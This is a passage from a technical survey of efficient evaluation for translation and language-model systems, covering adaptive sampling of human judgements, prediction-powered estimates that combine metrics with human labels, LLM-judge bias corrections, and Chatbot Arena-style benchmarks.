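To derive the sampling rule, Zouhar and colleagues replace the ranking error with a simpler quantity, the weighted sum of the variances of the systems' averages. If all scores have variance σ² and system m receives n_m judgements, this sum is

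Σ ω_m σ² / n_m

For a fixed total number of judgements, the sum is smallest when n_m is proportional to √ω_m. With weights of 1/rank², n_m is therefore proportional to 1/rank. If all places matter equally, each system gets the same number of judgements. An evaluator who cares only about the order of the top three can set the weights accordingly.

The derivation does not account for how far apart the systems are. If the leader is 20 points ahead, 1/rank sampling still gives it the most judgements, although its place is already clear. The assumption of equal variance also fails in the real data, where scores varied somewhat less for better systems.

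### Choosing the judgement that most reduces uncertainty

Zouhar and colleagues' alternative, confusion minimisation, takes both the gaps and the variances into account. For each pair, it estimates the chance P that the current order is correct from the difference in averages and its standard error. It then calculates P⁺, the same chance if system a had one more judgement and its average stayed the same. The next judgement goes to the system with the largest value of

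ω_a × Σ ω_b × (P⁺ − P)

where the sum runs over all the other systems b.

With equal weights and equal numbers of judgements, one more judgement helps most when two systems are about one standard error apart. The gain is then about three times as large as for a pair 0.2 standard errors apart, and 18 times as large as for a pair three standard errors apart. One more judgement barely changes the odds when two systems are nearly tied, so this rule doesn't simply favour the closest pairs, and it tends not to use the whole budget on a pair it cannot separate.

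It also suits evaluations where systems are added late. A new system has few judgements, so judging it reduces uncertainty quickly, and the system catches up without a separate round of judging.

### Results on 37 past evaluations

Zouhar and colleagues tested these methods on human scores from 37 WMT evaluations between 2023 and 2025, each covering one language pair in one year. The evaluations had an average of 15 systems and 570 items. They drew samples of many sizes from the existing scores and compared each sample's ranking with the ranking from all the scores. The table gives averages over the sample sizes. The last column gives more weight to the weakest systems.

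| Method | Weighted τ, top systems | Ordinary τ | Weighted τ, weak systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.920 |
| 1/rank sampling | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Confusion minimisation | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 | 0.915 |

Successive rejects drops the worst system after each phase, and successive halving drops the worse half. To choose which system people judge next, the upper confidence bound method picks the one with the highest sum of average score and a bonus that shrinks as people judge that system more.

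If the only possible error were to reverse the top two of 15 systems, the score of 0.924 for equal shares would mean making that error in about 11% of samples, and the score of 0.951 for 1/rank sampling would mean making it in about 7%. Zouhar and colleagues also tested a method that used all the human scores to choose each judgement so that it improved the ranking as much as possible. This method also scored 0.951, which suggests that a better way of choosing systems would add little on these data.

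The gain may be larger with more systems, because there are more to waste judgements on. In simulated evaluations with 50 systems, 1/rank sampling raised the weighted τ from 0.937 to 0.977 when all systems' scores were equally noisy. The improvement was similar when judges could only mark answers right or wrong.

These tests treat the full human evaluation as the truth, so they show how well a small sample reproduces a large one, but not whether the large one was right. If annotators prefer literal translations, for example, adaptive sampling will find the most literal system sooner, even if it isn't the best. The agreement is also somewhat inflated, because each sample is part of the data it is checked against.

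### Less precision for weaker systems

The loss further down the ranking was small on average. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, and lowering ordinary τ from 0.892 to 0.885 raises the number of pairs in the wrong order from about 5.7 to about 6.0. The upper confidence bound method ranked the top systems better than equal shares did and had a higher ordinary τ, but it ranked the weakest systems slightly worse. It spreads judgements fairly evenly because its bonus is large. With the settings in these tests, a system with 150 of 3,000 judgements would have a bonus of 33 points on a 100-point scale.

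A company choosing one translation system doesn't need to know the order of the worst candidates. That order matters more in a public competition, where a small research group may want to know whether its system beat another small one. In 2026, WMT's constrained systems competed only against each other, and the best of them might have ranked eighth overall. Sampling by overall rank would give that system one-eighth as many judgements as the leader, even though those judgements would help determine the winner of its track. The organisers could instead rank systems within each track when choosing which to judge next, but this would make the results at the very top somewhat less precise.

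### When annotators change their standards

As adaptive sampling selects weak systems less often, the average translation annotators see gets better, and they may begin to judge harshly what they would have accepted earlier. Zouhar and colleagues describe this drift as a practical risk of most of their methods and leave the solution to designers of annotation protocols.

The damage depends on how the evaluator compares the systems. Suppose two systems are equally good, and scores drift steadily down by 4 points over the evaluation. If the evaluator drops one system halfway, its average falls by only 1 point, because all its judgements come from the first half. The system that stays to the end loses 2 points on average and appears worse. With 1/rank sampling and a stable ranking, both systems receive judgements throughout and lose 2 points each, so the comparison remains fair.

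However, the comparison becomes unfair if the evaluator uses only the items that both systems share. People go through the list twice as fast for the leader as for the runner-up. If they have judged the runner-up on 400 items by the end, they judged the leader on those same items during the first half. The leader's scores on the shared items are therefore only 1 point too low, while the runner-up's are 2 points too low. A paired test would show a false 1-point lead, which is enough to mislead in a close contest.

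WMT's contrastive protocol should reduce this problem, because annotators see several translations of a document at once and apply the same standard to all of them. The protocol helps only with comparisons between translations on the same screen. A team that uses separate screens could measure the drift by asking annotators to rescore some early items near the end.

### Adaptive sampling with pairwise votes

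Preference tests avoid drift in a similar way, since judges see both outputs together. They also complicate the choice of what to judge, because the evaluator has to pick pairs of systems. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so 3,000 votes spread evenly would give each pair only about 16.

Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, used duelling bandits, a family of algorithms that choose which two options to compare next. Zouhar and colleagues describe the method as a duelling version of the upper confidence bound algorithm, applied to translation and other tasks. Such an algorithm generally estimates how often each system might beat each of the others, allowing for the uncertainty that comes from having few votes, and concentrates on pairs that include a possible overall winner. Once a system has clearly lost to another, there is little to gain from showing it again.

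A duelling bandit suits a team that wants a single winner and whose judges find it easier to say which output is better than to give a score. But a vote does not record how much better one output is, and judges must read two outputs for each vote. Zouhar and colleagues score outputs individually and aim for a ranking, so they can also report how far apart the leading systems are. Their weighting can still put most of the judging effort into finding the winner.

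### Judging only the items that differ

Choosing which items people judge can also reduce the number of judgements needed. WMT, for example, limited its 2025 human evaluation to the inputs whose translations differed most. If two systems produce the same translation, any difference between their scores is annotator noise, and an annotator who notices that the translations are identical will score them equally.

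Suppose that two systems translate half of the inputs identically. On the other half, one system scores 2 points higher on average, and the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 25. The true gap over the whole test set is then 1 point. Detecting the difference between the systems with 80% power takes about 2,460 randomly chosen inputs, but only about 1,230 if people judge just the inputs on which the translations differ.

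The measured gap also doubles, from 1 point to 2. The order of the systems is right, but a reader who takes 2 points as the difference on ordinary text will overestimate the benefit of switching. In this simple case, the team can correct the gap by multiplying it by the share of inputs that differ. With twenty systems the correction is harder, because two of them may translate an input identically while the others differ.

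The choice of items can also change how the systems rank. Translations may differ most on slang or badly transcribed speech. A system that handles slang well could win an evaluation made up of such texts without being the best on the documents a company actually translates. To guard against this, a team can add a random sample of ordinary items and check that the ranking of the leading systems stays the same.

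*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) studies how to choose items so that a smaller evaluation gives much the same result as the full one. Besides diversity, an evaluator can consider how difficult an item is, how much scores on it vary, and how well it separates good systems from bad ones. A long document may be informative but take an annotator as long as several short ones, so the evaluator can divide each item's expected usefulness by the time it takes to judge and start with the items that have the highest ratio.

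### Why difficult-first ordering biases simple averages

If people judge every system on the same items, starting with difficult ones lowers every system's average. Under adaptive sampling, systems receive different numbers of judgements, so those with few judgements have been tested only on the difficult items at the start of the list.

Suppose system A has scores of 70, 80 and 90 on three items, ordered from hardest to easiest. People have judged system B only on the first item, where it scored 72. A's average is 80 and B's is 72, although B did better on the only item they share. B's low average reduces its chance of being picked again, so the error can persist.

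Zouhar and colleagues correct for this with a model that treats each score as the sum of a system's quality, an item's difficulty and noise:

r = q + d + noise

They choose the values of q and d that best fit the scores collected so far, then use them to fill in the missing scores. In the example, B scores 2 points higher than A on the shared item, so the model predicts scores of 82 and 92 for B on the other two. B's average becomes 82, which is higher than A's.

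The correction was tested with difficulty estimated from MetricX scores averaged over systems, and cost estimated from annotation time. The table shows the weighted τ for different item orders.

| Item order | Equal shares | 1/rank, simple averages | 1/rank, item-difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easiest first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hardest first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
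| Hardest first, relative to cost | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

When the evaluator used simple averages, starting with the hardest items made 1/rank sampling less accurate, but using the model removed that loss. Easy items were a poor choice even with equal shares, probably because most systems do well on them. The best result, 0.962, came from combining sampling by rank, starting with the items that were most difficult relative to their cost, and correcting for difficulty. Compared with equal shares and random items, this halved the weighted share of pairs in the wrong order, from 3.8% to 1.9%.

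This design uses the metric only to choose which items people read, which is safer than using it to screen out systems. If MetricX's estimate of an item's difficulty is wrong, annotators waste some time on an uninformative item, but no system is excluded from human evaluation.

The model assumes that a difficult item lowers every system's score by the same amount. Suppose instead that A scores 78 on hard items and 82 on easy ones, while B scores 74 and 86. On a test set with equal numbers of each, both average 80. If people have judged B only on hard items, the model will place it 4 points behind A, and the error will shrink slowly if few more judgements are collected. Including some easy items early in the list would show sooner that B does better than A on them.

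## Combining metric scores and human judgements in one estimate

The two-stage rule uses either the metric or human judges to decide each comparison, but a team can also combine them. People judge a random sample of the inputs, the metric scores all of them, and the team uses the human scores to correct the metric. The result, called a prediction-powered estimate, is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased, so the team needs neither a threshold nor a record of the metric's past errors. However, this only modestly reduces the number of human judgements needed, by between 9% and 19% with the best metrics in the largest test on translation data.

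### The estimate and its parts

Suppose that people judge two systems' translations of n inputs, and that the metric scores those translations and the translations of N further inputs. For each input, d is A's human score minus B's, and m is A's metric score minus B's. The estimate of the true gap is

estimate = λ × (average m on the further inputs) + average of (d − λm) on the judged inputs

The first term is the metric's own answer, multiplied by a weight λ. The second is the correction, which measures how far the weighted metric differences are from the human ones where both are available. Rearranging the terms gives a form that is easier to interpret:

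estimate = d_judged + λ × (m_further − m_judged)

Here d_judged, m_judged and m_further are averages. The estimate is the human average, adjusted for luck in which inputs people judged. If A's lead on the metric is bigger on the further inputs than on the judged ones, the judged inputs were probably unfavourable to A, so the estimate rises.

In an invented example, people rate A 3.0 points higher than B on average across 200 inputs. With a standard deviation of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 6.5, so B may be better. A's metric score is 4.0 points higher than B's on the same 200 inputs and 5.0 points higher on 1,800 others. With λ = 0.6, the combined estimate is 3.0 + 0.6 × (5.0 − 4.0), or 3.6 points. If the human and metric differences correlate at 0.6, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 6.4, which excludes zero.

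### Why the metric's bias cancels

Because the judged inputs are a random sample, m_judged and m_further have the same expected value, whatever the metric measures. The bracket therefore has an expected value of zero, and the estimate has the same expected value as d_judged, which is the true gap. If the metric overrated A by another 10 points on every input, its two averages would be 14.0 and 15.0, and the estimate would still be 3.6.

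This makes the method suitable for systems like Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers trained it on metrics. The team doesn't need to know how such a system was built, because its metric scores are inflated on the judged inputs too.

The argument fails if the judged inputs are not a random sample. Judging the inputs on which translations differed most, as WMT did in 2025, or starting with the hardest inputs would invalidate it unless the team reweights the scores to allow for the selection. The method also corrects the metric only towards the preferences of the people who did the judging. If they prefer literal translations, systems that translate literally will get higher estimates.

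The weight λ can take any value without causing bias, as long as the team fixes it in advance. At 0, the estimate is the plain human average. At 1, it takes metric differences at face value. The value that gives the smallest variance is

λ = r × (s_d / s_m) × N / (n + N)

where s_d and s_m are the standard deviations of d and m, and r is the correlation between them. The ratio s_d/s_m converts metric points into human points, so the metric can use any scale. In the example, s_m is 22.5 and λ is 0.6 × (25/22.5) × 0.9, or 0.6. If the metric is uninformative, r is near zero and so is λ, which leaves the human average almost unchanged. A metric that tends to disagree with people gets a negative weight and can still help.

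### How many judgements the metric saves

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(s_d² / n) × (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

The first factor is the variance of the human average alone. When N is much larger than n, the second factor is close to 1 − r², so the share of human labels saved is about r².

| Correlation r | Labels saved | Labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
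| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 640 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

The correlation here is between human and metric score differences across inputs, for a single pair of systems. It can be low even for a metric that ranks systems very well. Suppose the true gap between systems A and B is 5 points, and a metric scores A 5 points above B on every input. The metric gives the correct gap, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because it cannot show which inputs favour A more than usual.

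LLM judges of chat assistants may have this problem. In Han and Kim's data, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ordered 34 of 36 pairs of systems as voters did, but its kappa on single comparisons was 0.30. Kappa roughly equals the correlation when there are two verdicts and they are about equally common. If those conditions hold here, using Flash-Lite would reduce the number of votes needed by only about 9%.

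### Results on six translation datasets

The clearest evidence on savings comes from Gao and colleagues, who used six WMT datasets. Each had 11 to 17 systems, 1,098 to 1,955 inputs with human scores, and 25 to 35 metrics. The researchers treated each full dataset as the truth, then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with metric scores only.

The combined test detected true differences more often than a test using human scores alone. Even with GEMBA, whose own intervals had usually missed the true difference, the combined estimate's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

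Metrics can be compared by their prediction-powered saving ratio, which is r² averaged over every pair of systems. The table shows the best metric on each dataset, with BLEU for comparison.

| Dataset | Best metric | Labels saved | Saved with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
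| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

A team that would have bought 1,000 judgements could therefore have bought 814 to 907 instead. In the running example, 600 judgements for each finalist gave 80% power to detect a gap of 2.9 points. Adding MetricX scores for another 5,400 inputs, at the Czech–Ukrainian rate, would lower the detectable gap to 2.7 points.

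Gao and colleagues also counted the labels each pair of systems needed to reach 80% power, with and without the metric. Across metrics, the correlation between the total number of labels saved and the saving ratio ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Most of the labels saved came from close pairs, because few can be saved on a pair that people can separate with only 50 labels.

The metrics that saved the most labels were often not the ones that ranked systems best. On the Japanese–English data, XLsim had the highest system-level correlation with human judgements of all 35 metrics, at 0.987, but came 19th for savings, at 5.6%. On the English–Chinese data, prismSrc put only about 55% of system pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 88% for XCOMET-XXL, yet it would have saved 7.4% of labels, compared with 5.3% for XCOMET-XXL. The usual rankings of metrics are therefore an unreliable guide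 to choosing one for a combined estimate. A team can instead calculate each metric's saving ratio from the inputs that people have already judged.

Savings are low partly because metrics predict which inputs are hard better than they predict which system handled an input better. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, metric scores for one system's translations correlated with the human scores at 0.43 on average. For differences between two systems on the same input, the average correlation was 0.25. A hard input lowers both systems' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes the part that the metric predicted well.

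If people judged the two systems on different inputs, the loss of precision would be greater than the gain. Depending on the dataset, this unpaired design had 16% to 181% more variance than judging the same inputs when using human scores alone, and 11% to 167% more with the combined estimate.

The metrics in these tests are several years old, and current LLM judges may save more human judgements. Wu and colleagues found Gemini 3.5 Flash much better than trained metrics at ordering translations of the same text, which is closer to what the combined estimate requires. None of these studies measured Gemini's saving ratio.

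### False results in small samples

The team has to estimate λ and the variances from the judged inputs, and these estimates are unstable when there are few judged inputs. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good systems with 20 human labels and 800 metric scores. The usual test, which assumes a normal distribution, should have given false positives in 5% of trials, but it gave them in up to 12.3%. The rate was 10.4% even when the data were normal and the correlation was 0.7. When the researchers supplied the true variances and correlation, the rate was between 4.1% and 5.2%, so most of the excess false positives came from estimating those values.

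A permutation test avoided the problem. It swaps the two systems' human and metric scores together on a random half or so of the inputs, then recalculates the estimate, including λ. It does this 1,000 times and counts how often chance alone gives a lead at least as large as the observed one. Its false positive rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.1% with 20 labels. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it was slightly less likely than the usual test to detect a real difference.

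### Why noisy human scores limit the saving

The idea predates its current name. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used control variates, a statistical technique for making simulations more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalized the approach to any quantity that a model can predict, with valid confidence intervals and significance tests. Their version fixed λ at 1, and a follow-up the same year made it adjustable.

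Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and of answers to questions. Combining these judgements with the automatic metrics of the time reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%. ROUGE-L correlated well with human judgements of the average quality of question-answering systems, but the correlation for one system's individual answers was 0.31. More than half of the distinct answers in the data were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, usually because they used different words from the reference.

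They also showed that better metrics can solve only part of the problem. Let ρ be the metric's correlation with the average score an output would get from unlimited judges. Let γ be the variance of annotator noise divided by the variance of those average scores. The share of labels saved is then

ρ² / (1 + γ)

For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric would save at most half the labels. No metric can predict the random part of an annotator's score, which the team has to average out by collecting more judgements.

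Asking workers to correct each summary instead of rating it can reduce the noise. When the amount of editing served as the score, γ fell to 0.36, which raises the limit to 74%. But corrections cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings, and they measure something slightly different, since a summary that is easy to correct may still be dull or unhelpful.

Chaganty and colleagues proved that, for these values of ρ and γ, no unbiased estimate based on the same scores can guarantee a lower variance. A different formula therefore can't make up for a weak metric unless the team makes further assumptions or has more information about the outputs.

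### Planning the number of judgements

A team has to decide how many judgements to buy before it has the results. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out the number for a fixed supply of inputs. If a human evaluation alone would need n_H inputs, the combined evaluation needs n, where

n = n_H × (1 − r² × N / (n + N))

Because n appears on both sides, finding it means solving a quadratic equation. When s is 25, people need to judge about 1,230 inputs to detect a 2-point gap with 80% power without the metric. If the correlation is 0.6 and the metric scores 2,000 further inputs, they need to judge about 925. That falls to about 820 with 10,000 further inputs and about 785 with an unlimited supply. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the gains levelled off once the metric had scored 10 to 20 further inputs for each one that people judged.

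Their examples come from biology and medicine, but they show how much the reduction in labelling depends on the accuracy of the prediction and the amount of unlabelled data. In one, researchers comparing the shares of two types of pancreatic cell would need to label 785 cells by hand without predictions. A prediction from the activity of a single gene has an r² of 0.97, but with only 500 unlabelled cells available, they would still have to label 325. In another, age, weight and similar facts predict blood pressure with an r² of 0.26, which reduces the number of patients to measure from 187 to 142.

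The melanoma example is the most relevant to AI systems that rarely fail. Only 1.8% of the skin images showed melanoma. The best model scored a random melanoma higher than a random harmless image 83% of the time, yet it reduced the labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. When few cases are positive, even a fairly good predictor produces so many false alarms that r² stays low. A team estimating how often a translation system makes a rare but dangerous error would have the same problem.

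To plan the evaluation, the team needs a value for r, which it can estimate from a pilot or from past evaluations of similar systems. Chen and colleagues found that their formulas were least accurate with fewer than about 25 labels. The formulas also assume that inputs are independent, but passages from the same document are not.

### Preference votes and different kinds of input

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to preferences in *AutoEval Done Right* (2025). For two systems, d is 1 if a person prefers A and 0 if the person prefers B, and m is an LLM judge's verdict on the same pair of outputs. Suppose people vote on 400 prompts and prefer A on 53%. The judge picks A on 60% of those prompts and on 58% of 8,000 others. With λ at 0.3, the estimate of A's win rate is 53% + 0.3 × (58% − 60%), or 52.4%. The judge's verdicts alone would give about 58%.

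To compare many systems, evaluators usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two systems' strengths. The same correction applies to the equations that determine the strengths, so a large set of judge verdicts and a smaller set of human votes can produce one ranking.

A metric may also be more accurate on some kinds of input than on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues address this in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) by dividing the inputs into groups, making a separate estimate for each, and averaging the estimates, weighted by group size.

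Suppose half the inputs are news, where human and metric differences correlate at 0.6, and half are social media posts, where they don't correlate at all. If the scores are otherwise similar, the correlation over all inputs is 0.3 and a single λ saves 9% of the labels. Using a λ of about 0.6 for news and 0 for posts saves 18%. Moving some labels from news to posts, where the metric doesn't help, raises the saving to 19%. The team has to choose the groups before it sees the human scores, and each group needs enough labels to estimate its own λ.

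### Correcting with a judge's error rates

When outputs are simply right or wrong, a team can use a judge's error rates instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates two rates from a set of outputs that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. The corrected share of correct outputs is

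(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of a metric that passed 54% of A's outputs and 55% of B's, sensitivity was 70% for both systems, and specificity was 70% for A but 60% for B. The formula correctly gives 60% for A and 50% for B. But if the team had estimated specificity from A's outputs and used it for both systems, B's corrected score would have been 62.5%, higher than A's.

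*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because calibration that suits one model may not suit the other. A team that uses error rates should therefore estimate them separately for each system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the error rates in the statistical model and lets them vary between kinds of output.

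All these methods still require human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a popular alternative, fitting a model to the judge's comparisons that includes both quality and the judge's preferences in presentation. It finds that the comparisons contain no information about how much of a system's success comes from each, so the split depends entirely on the model's assumptions. A few trusted labels can test those assumptions for a particular judge and task.

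### When the judge is no better than the system

Developers often want to evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the required number of human labels by more than half.

The saving formula shows why, for outputs that are right or wrong. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also correct 90% of the time. The correlation is highest if the judge never passes a wrong output, so that all its mistakes are correct outputs that it fails. It then fails 20% of the outputs, and half of those are correct. In this best case, r² is 0.44. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the most that such a judge can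 save is

(2p − 1) / (2p)

That is 17% for a model that is right 60% of the time and 49% for one that is right 99% of the time. It approaches one half but never reaches it. (A judge that was nearly always wrong would be an exception, since the team could reverse its verdicts.)

The condition is about the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. When a question has two possible answers and the judge answers it, then checks whether the model agrees, its verdicts are exactly as accurate as its answers. On other tasks, checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A judge that can see a reference answer, or run the code a model has written, may be more accurate than the model, and then the limit doesn't apply. Even where the limit does apply, the saving may be far below one half. None of the metrics in Gao and colleagues' tests saved even a fifth.

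### When a biased estimate is more accurate

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. The combined estimate uses the metric only to adjust for chance in the choice of inputs, and ignores which system scores higher on the metric. That ranking is useful evidence if past evaluations show that metric bias is usually small.

Suppose people judge 100 inputs, s is 25 and the metric saves 12% of labels. The combined estimate then has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If metric bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier model, the metric alone is more accurate. The team could reduce the error further by averaging the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. The metric would get 58% of the weight, and the typical error would fall to 1.5 points.

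But this brings back the risk that the combined estimate removed. If developers had tuned one system to the metric and its scores were 6 points too high, the weighted average would be wrong by about 3.5 points. With 2,500 judged inputs, the metric would get only about 5% of the weight and the error would be 0.3 points. A team with few judgements and ordinary systems may reasonably accept some bias, but the unbiased estimate is safer when the team knows little about how a system was built.

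### Sending uncertain items to people

Another way to combine the two is to let an LLM judge decide the items it is confident about and have people decide the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi developed a version of this in *Trust or Escalate* (2025), in which a cheap judge passes low-confidence comparisons to a stronger one. If no judge is confident enough, the procedure gives no verdict, and a team can send the comparison to people.

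The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the procedure uses a set of human-labelled comparisons to set the confidence threshold. This guarantees, with high probability, that the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the comparisons it decides, provided the new comparisons resemble the labelled ones. If the labelled set covers many systems, agreement could be 95% for most pairs and well below 90% for the pair the team cares about.

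Even if the guarantee holds for that pair, it limits only the number of errors, so most of them could still favour one system. Suppose that people would prefer A on exactly half of 1,000 comparisons. The judge is confident on 700 of them and agrees with people on 90% of those, which leaves 70 errors. If 60 of the errors favour A, perhaps because A's answers are longer, the judge gives A 400 of the 700 instead of 350. People split the other 300 evenly. A therefore wins 550 of the 1,000 comparisons, which looks like a clear lead although the systems are equal.

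In the worst case, all 70 errors favour the same system, raising its win rate by 7 percentage points. A team could therefore trust the winner if its win rate were well above 57%, but not if it were closer to 50%. Escalation then has the same weakness as the two-stage rule, because the judge's bias can determine the result of a close comparison without anyone noticing.

Human verdicts on the uncertain items cannot reveal this bias, because the errors are in items that people never saw. They also cannot replace the full comparison. If 70% of comparisons were clear, and A won 60% of those and 40% of the uncertain ones, it would win 54% overall, but people would judge only the uncertain ones, where it usually lost.

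The remedy is to have people also check a random sample of the items the judge was confident about. In the example, a sample of 140 from the 700 would contain about 12 errors in A's favour and 2 in B's, a difference of 10. Multiplying by 5 to cover all 700 items gives about 50 excess wins for A, and subtracting them brings A back to 500. Escalation then becomes a form of Fisch and colleagues' method with two groups of inputs, where people check every item in the uncertain group and a random sample of the confident one.

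## Results from chat assistants, speech synthesis and search

Outside translation and summarisation, researchers have compared automatic and human rankings of chat assistants, synthetic speech and search engines. For chat assistants, an LLM judge replaces users who vote between two answers. For speech, a neural network predicts the ratings that listeners would give. For search, a language model labels which documents are relevant to a query, and a formula turns those labels into a score for each search engine. The automatic and human rankings usually agree well when the systems vary widely in quality, but some of the disagreements have little to do with how close the systems are.

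### Chatbot Arena and the benchmarks built to predict it

Chatbot Arena's operators rank models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. If systems A and B have strengths S_A and S_B, A's chance of winning a vote is

e^(S_A) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

The leaderboard rescales the strengths so that a 40-point lead means a win rate of about 56%. In a reply to critics, Arena says it shows users the best models more often, whichever company made them. Leading systems therefore get votes faster, much as they do under adaptive sampling.

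Developers who cannot wait for human votes use automatic benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built one called Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for domain knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with low scores and drew two from each of 250 topics. The judge compares each of a new model's 500 answers with one from an older model, GPT-4-0314, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. The 1,000 comparisons cost about $20.

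AlpacaEval works similarly, with 805 prompts and a later version of GPT-4 as the reference. Its length-controlled version corrects for LLM judges' tendency to favour long answers. Li and colleagues compared both with MT-Bench, an older benchmark, on 20 models that Chatbot Arena had also ranked. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores.

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
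|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with voters | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ with voters | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement with voters | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

### What separability measures

Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. Of the 190 possible pairs among twenty models, Arena-Hard separated 166 and MT-Bench 43. Developers often compare versions of the same model, so a benchmark that leaves most pairs unresolved is of little use to them, even if its overall ranking closely matches the voters' ranking.

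The criterion is stricter than a significance test, so some pairs that count as unseparated differ significantly. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their difference is significant once it reaches 2.8 standard errors, but their intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart.

High separability shows that a benchmark would give much the same result on another sample of prompts, but it doesn't show that people would agree with that result. With enough prompts, a program that scored answers by length would separate most models. Li and colleagues' results with different judges on the same 500 prompts illustrate the difference between separability and agreement with people.

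| Judge | Separability | Spearman correlation with voters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 0.71 |

As a judge, Claude 3 Opus separated slightly more pairs than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its ranking was much further from the voters'. The choice of prompts also matters. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 250 random prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the benchmark separated 75.6% of pairs, but its correlation with voters was only 0.46. With 250 prompts selected for difficulty and variety, it separated 86.7% of pairs and the correlation rose to 0.92.

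Separability also rises with the number of prompts, because more prompts narrow the intervals. But on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that a single judge's intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew. Separability depends on the mix of models too. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) tested a different group of models and reported a separability of 80% for Arena-Hard and 100% for Chatbot Arena, compared with 87.4% and 85.8% in Li and colleagues' data.

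Confidence agreement, the last row of the first table, is meant to combine the two properties. A pair counts as 1 if the benchmark and the voters both separate it and agree on the winner, −1 if both separate it and disagree, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues describe the result as an average over all pairs, but an average over all pairs could not exceed separability, and theirs does. They probably averaged only over the pairs that the voters separated.

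One of their experiments shows that a benchmark can separate two systems clearly and still rank them wrongly. When they instructed Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. Making the same adjustment to both the benchmark and the human votes raised the Spearman correlation between them from 0.95 to 0.99.

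### Judges as rankers of systems

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested far more judges in *JuStRank*. They collected answers to the Arena-Hard prompts from 63 systems and scored the answers in 48 ways. Eight of these used reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answer people prefer. The other 40 used ten language models, each with four kinds of instruction: give a score from 0 to 100, choose a label from "very bad" to "very good", say yes or no to whether the answer is good, or compare it with a reference answer. The human standard was Chatbot Arena's ranking on difficult English prompts.

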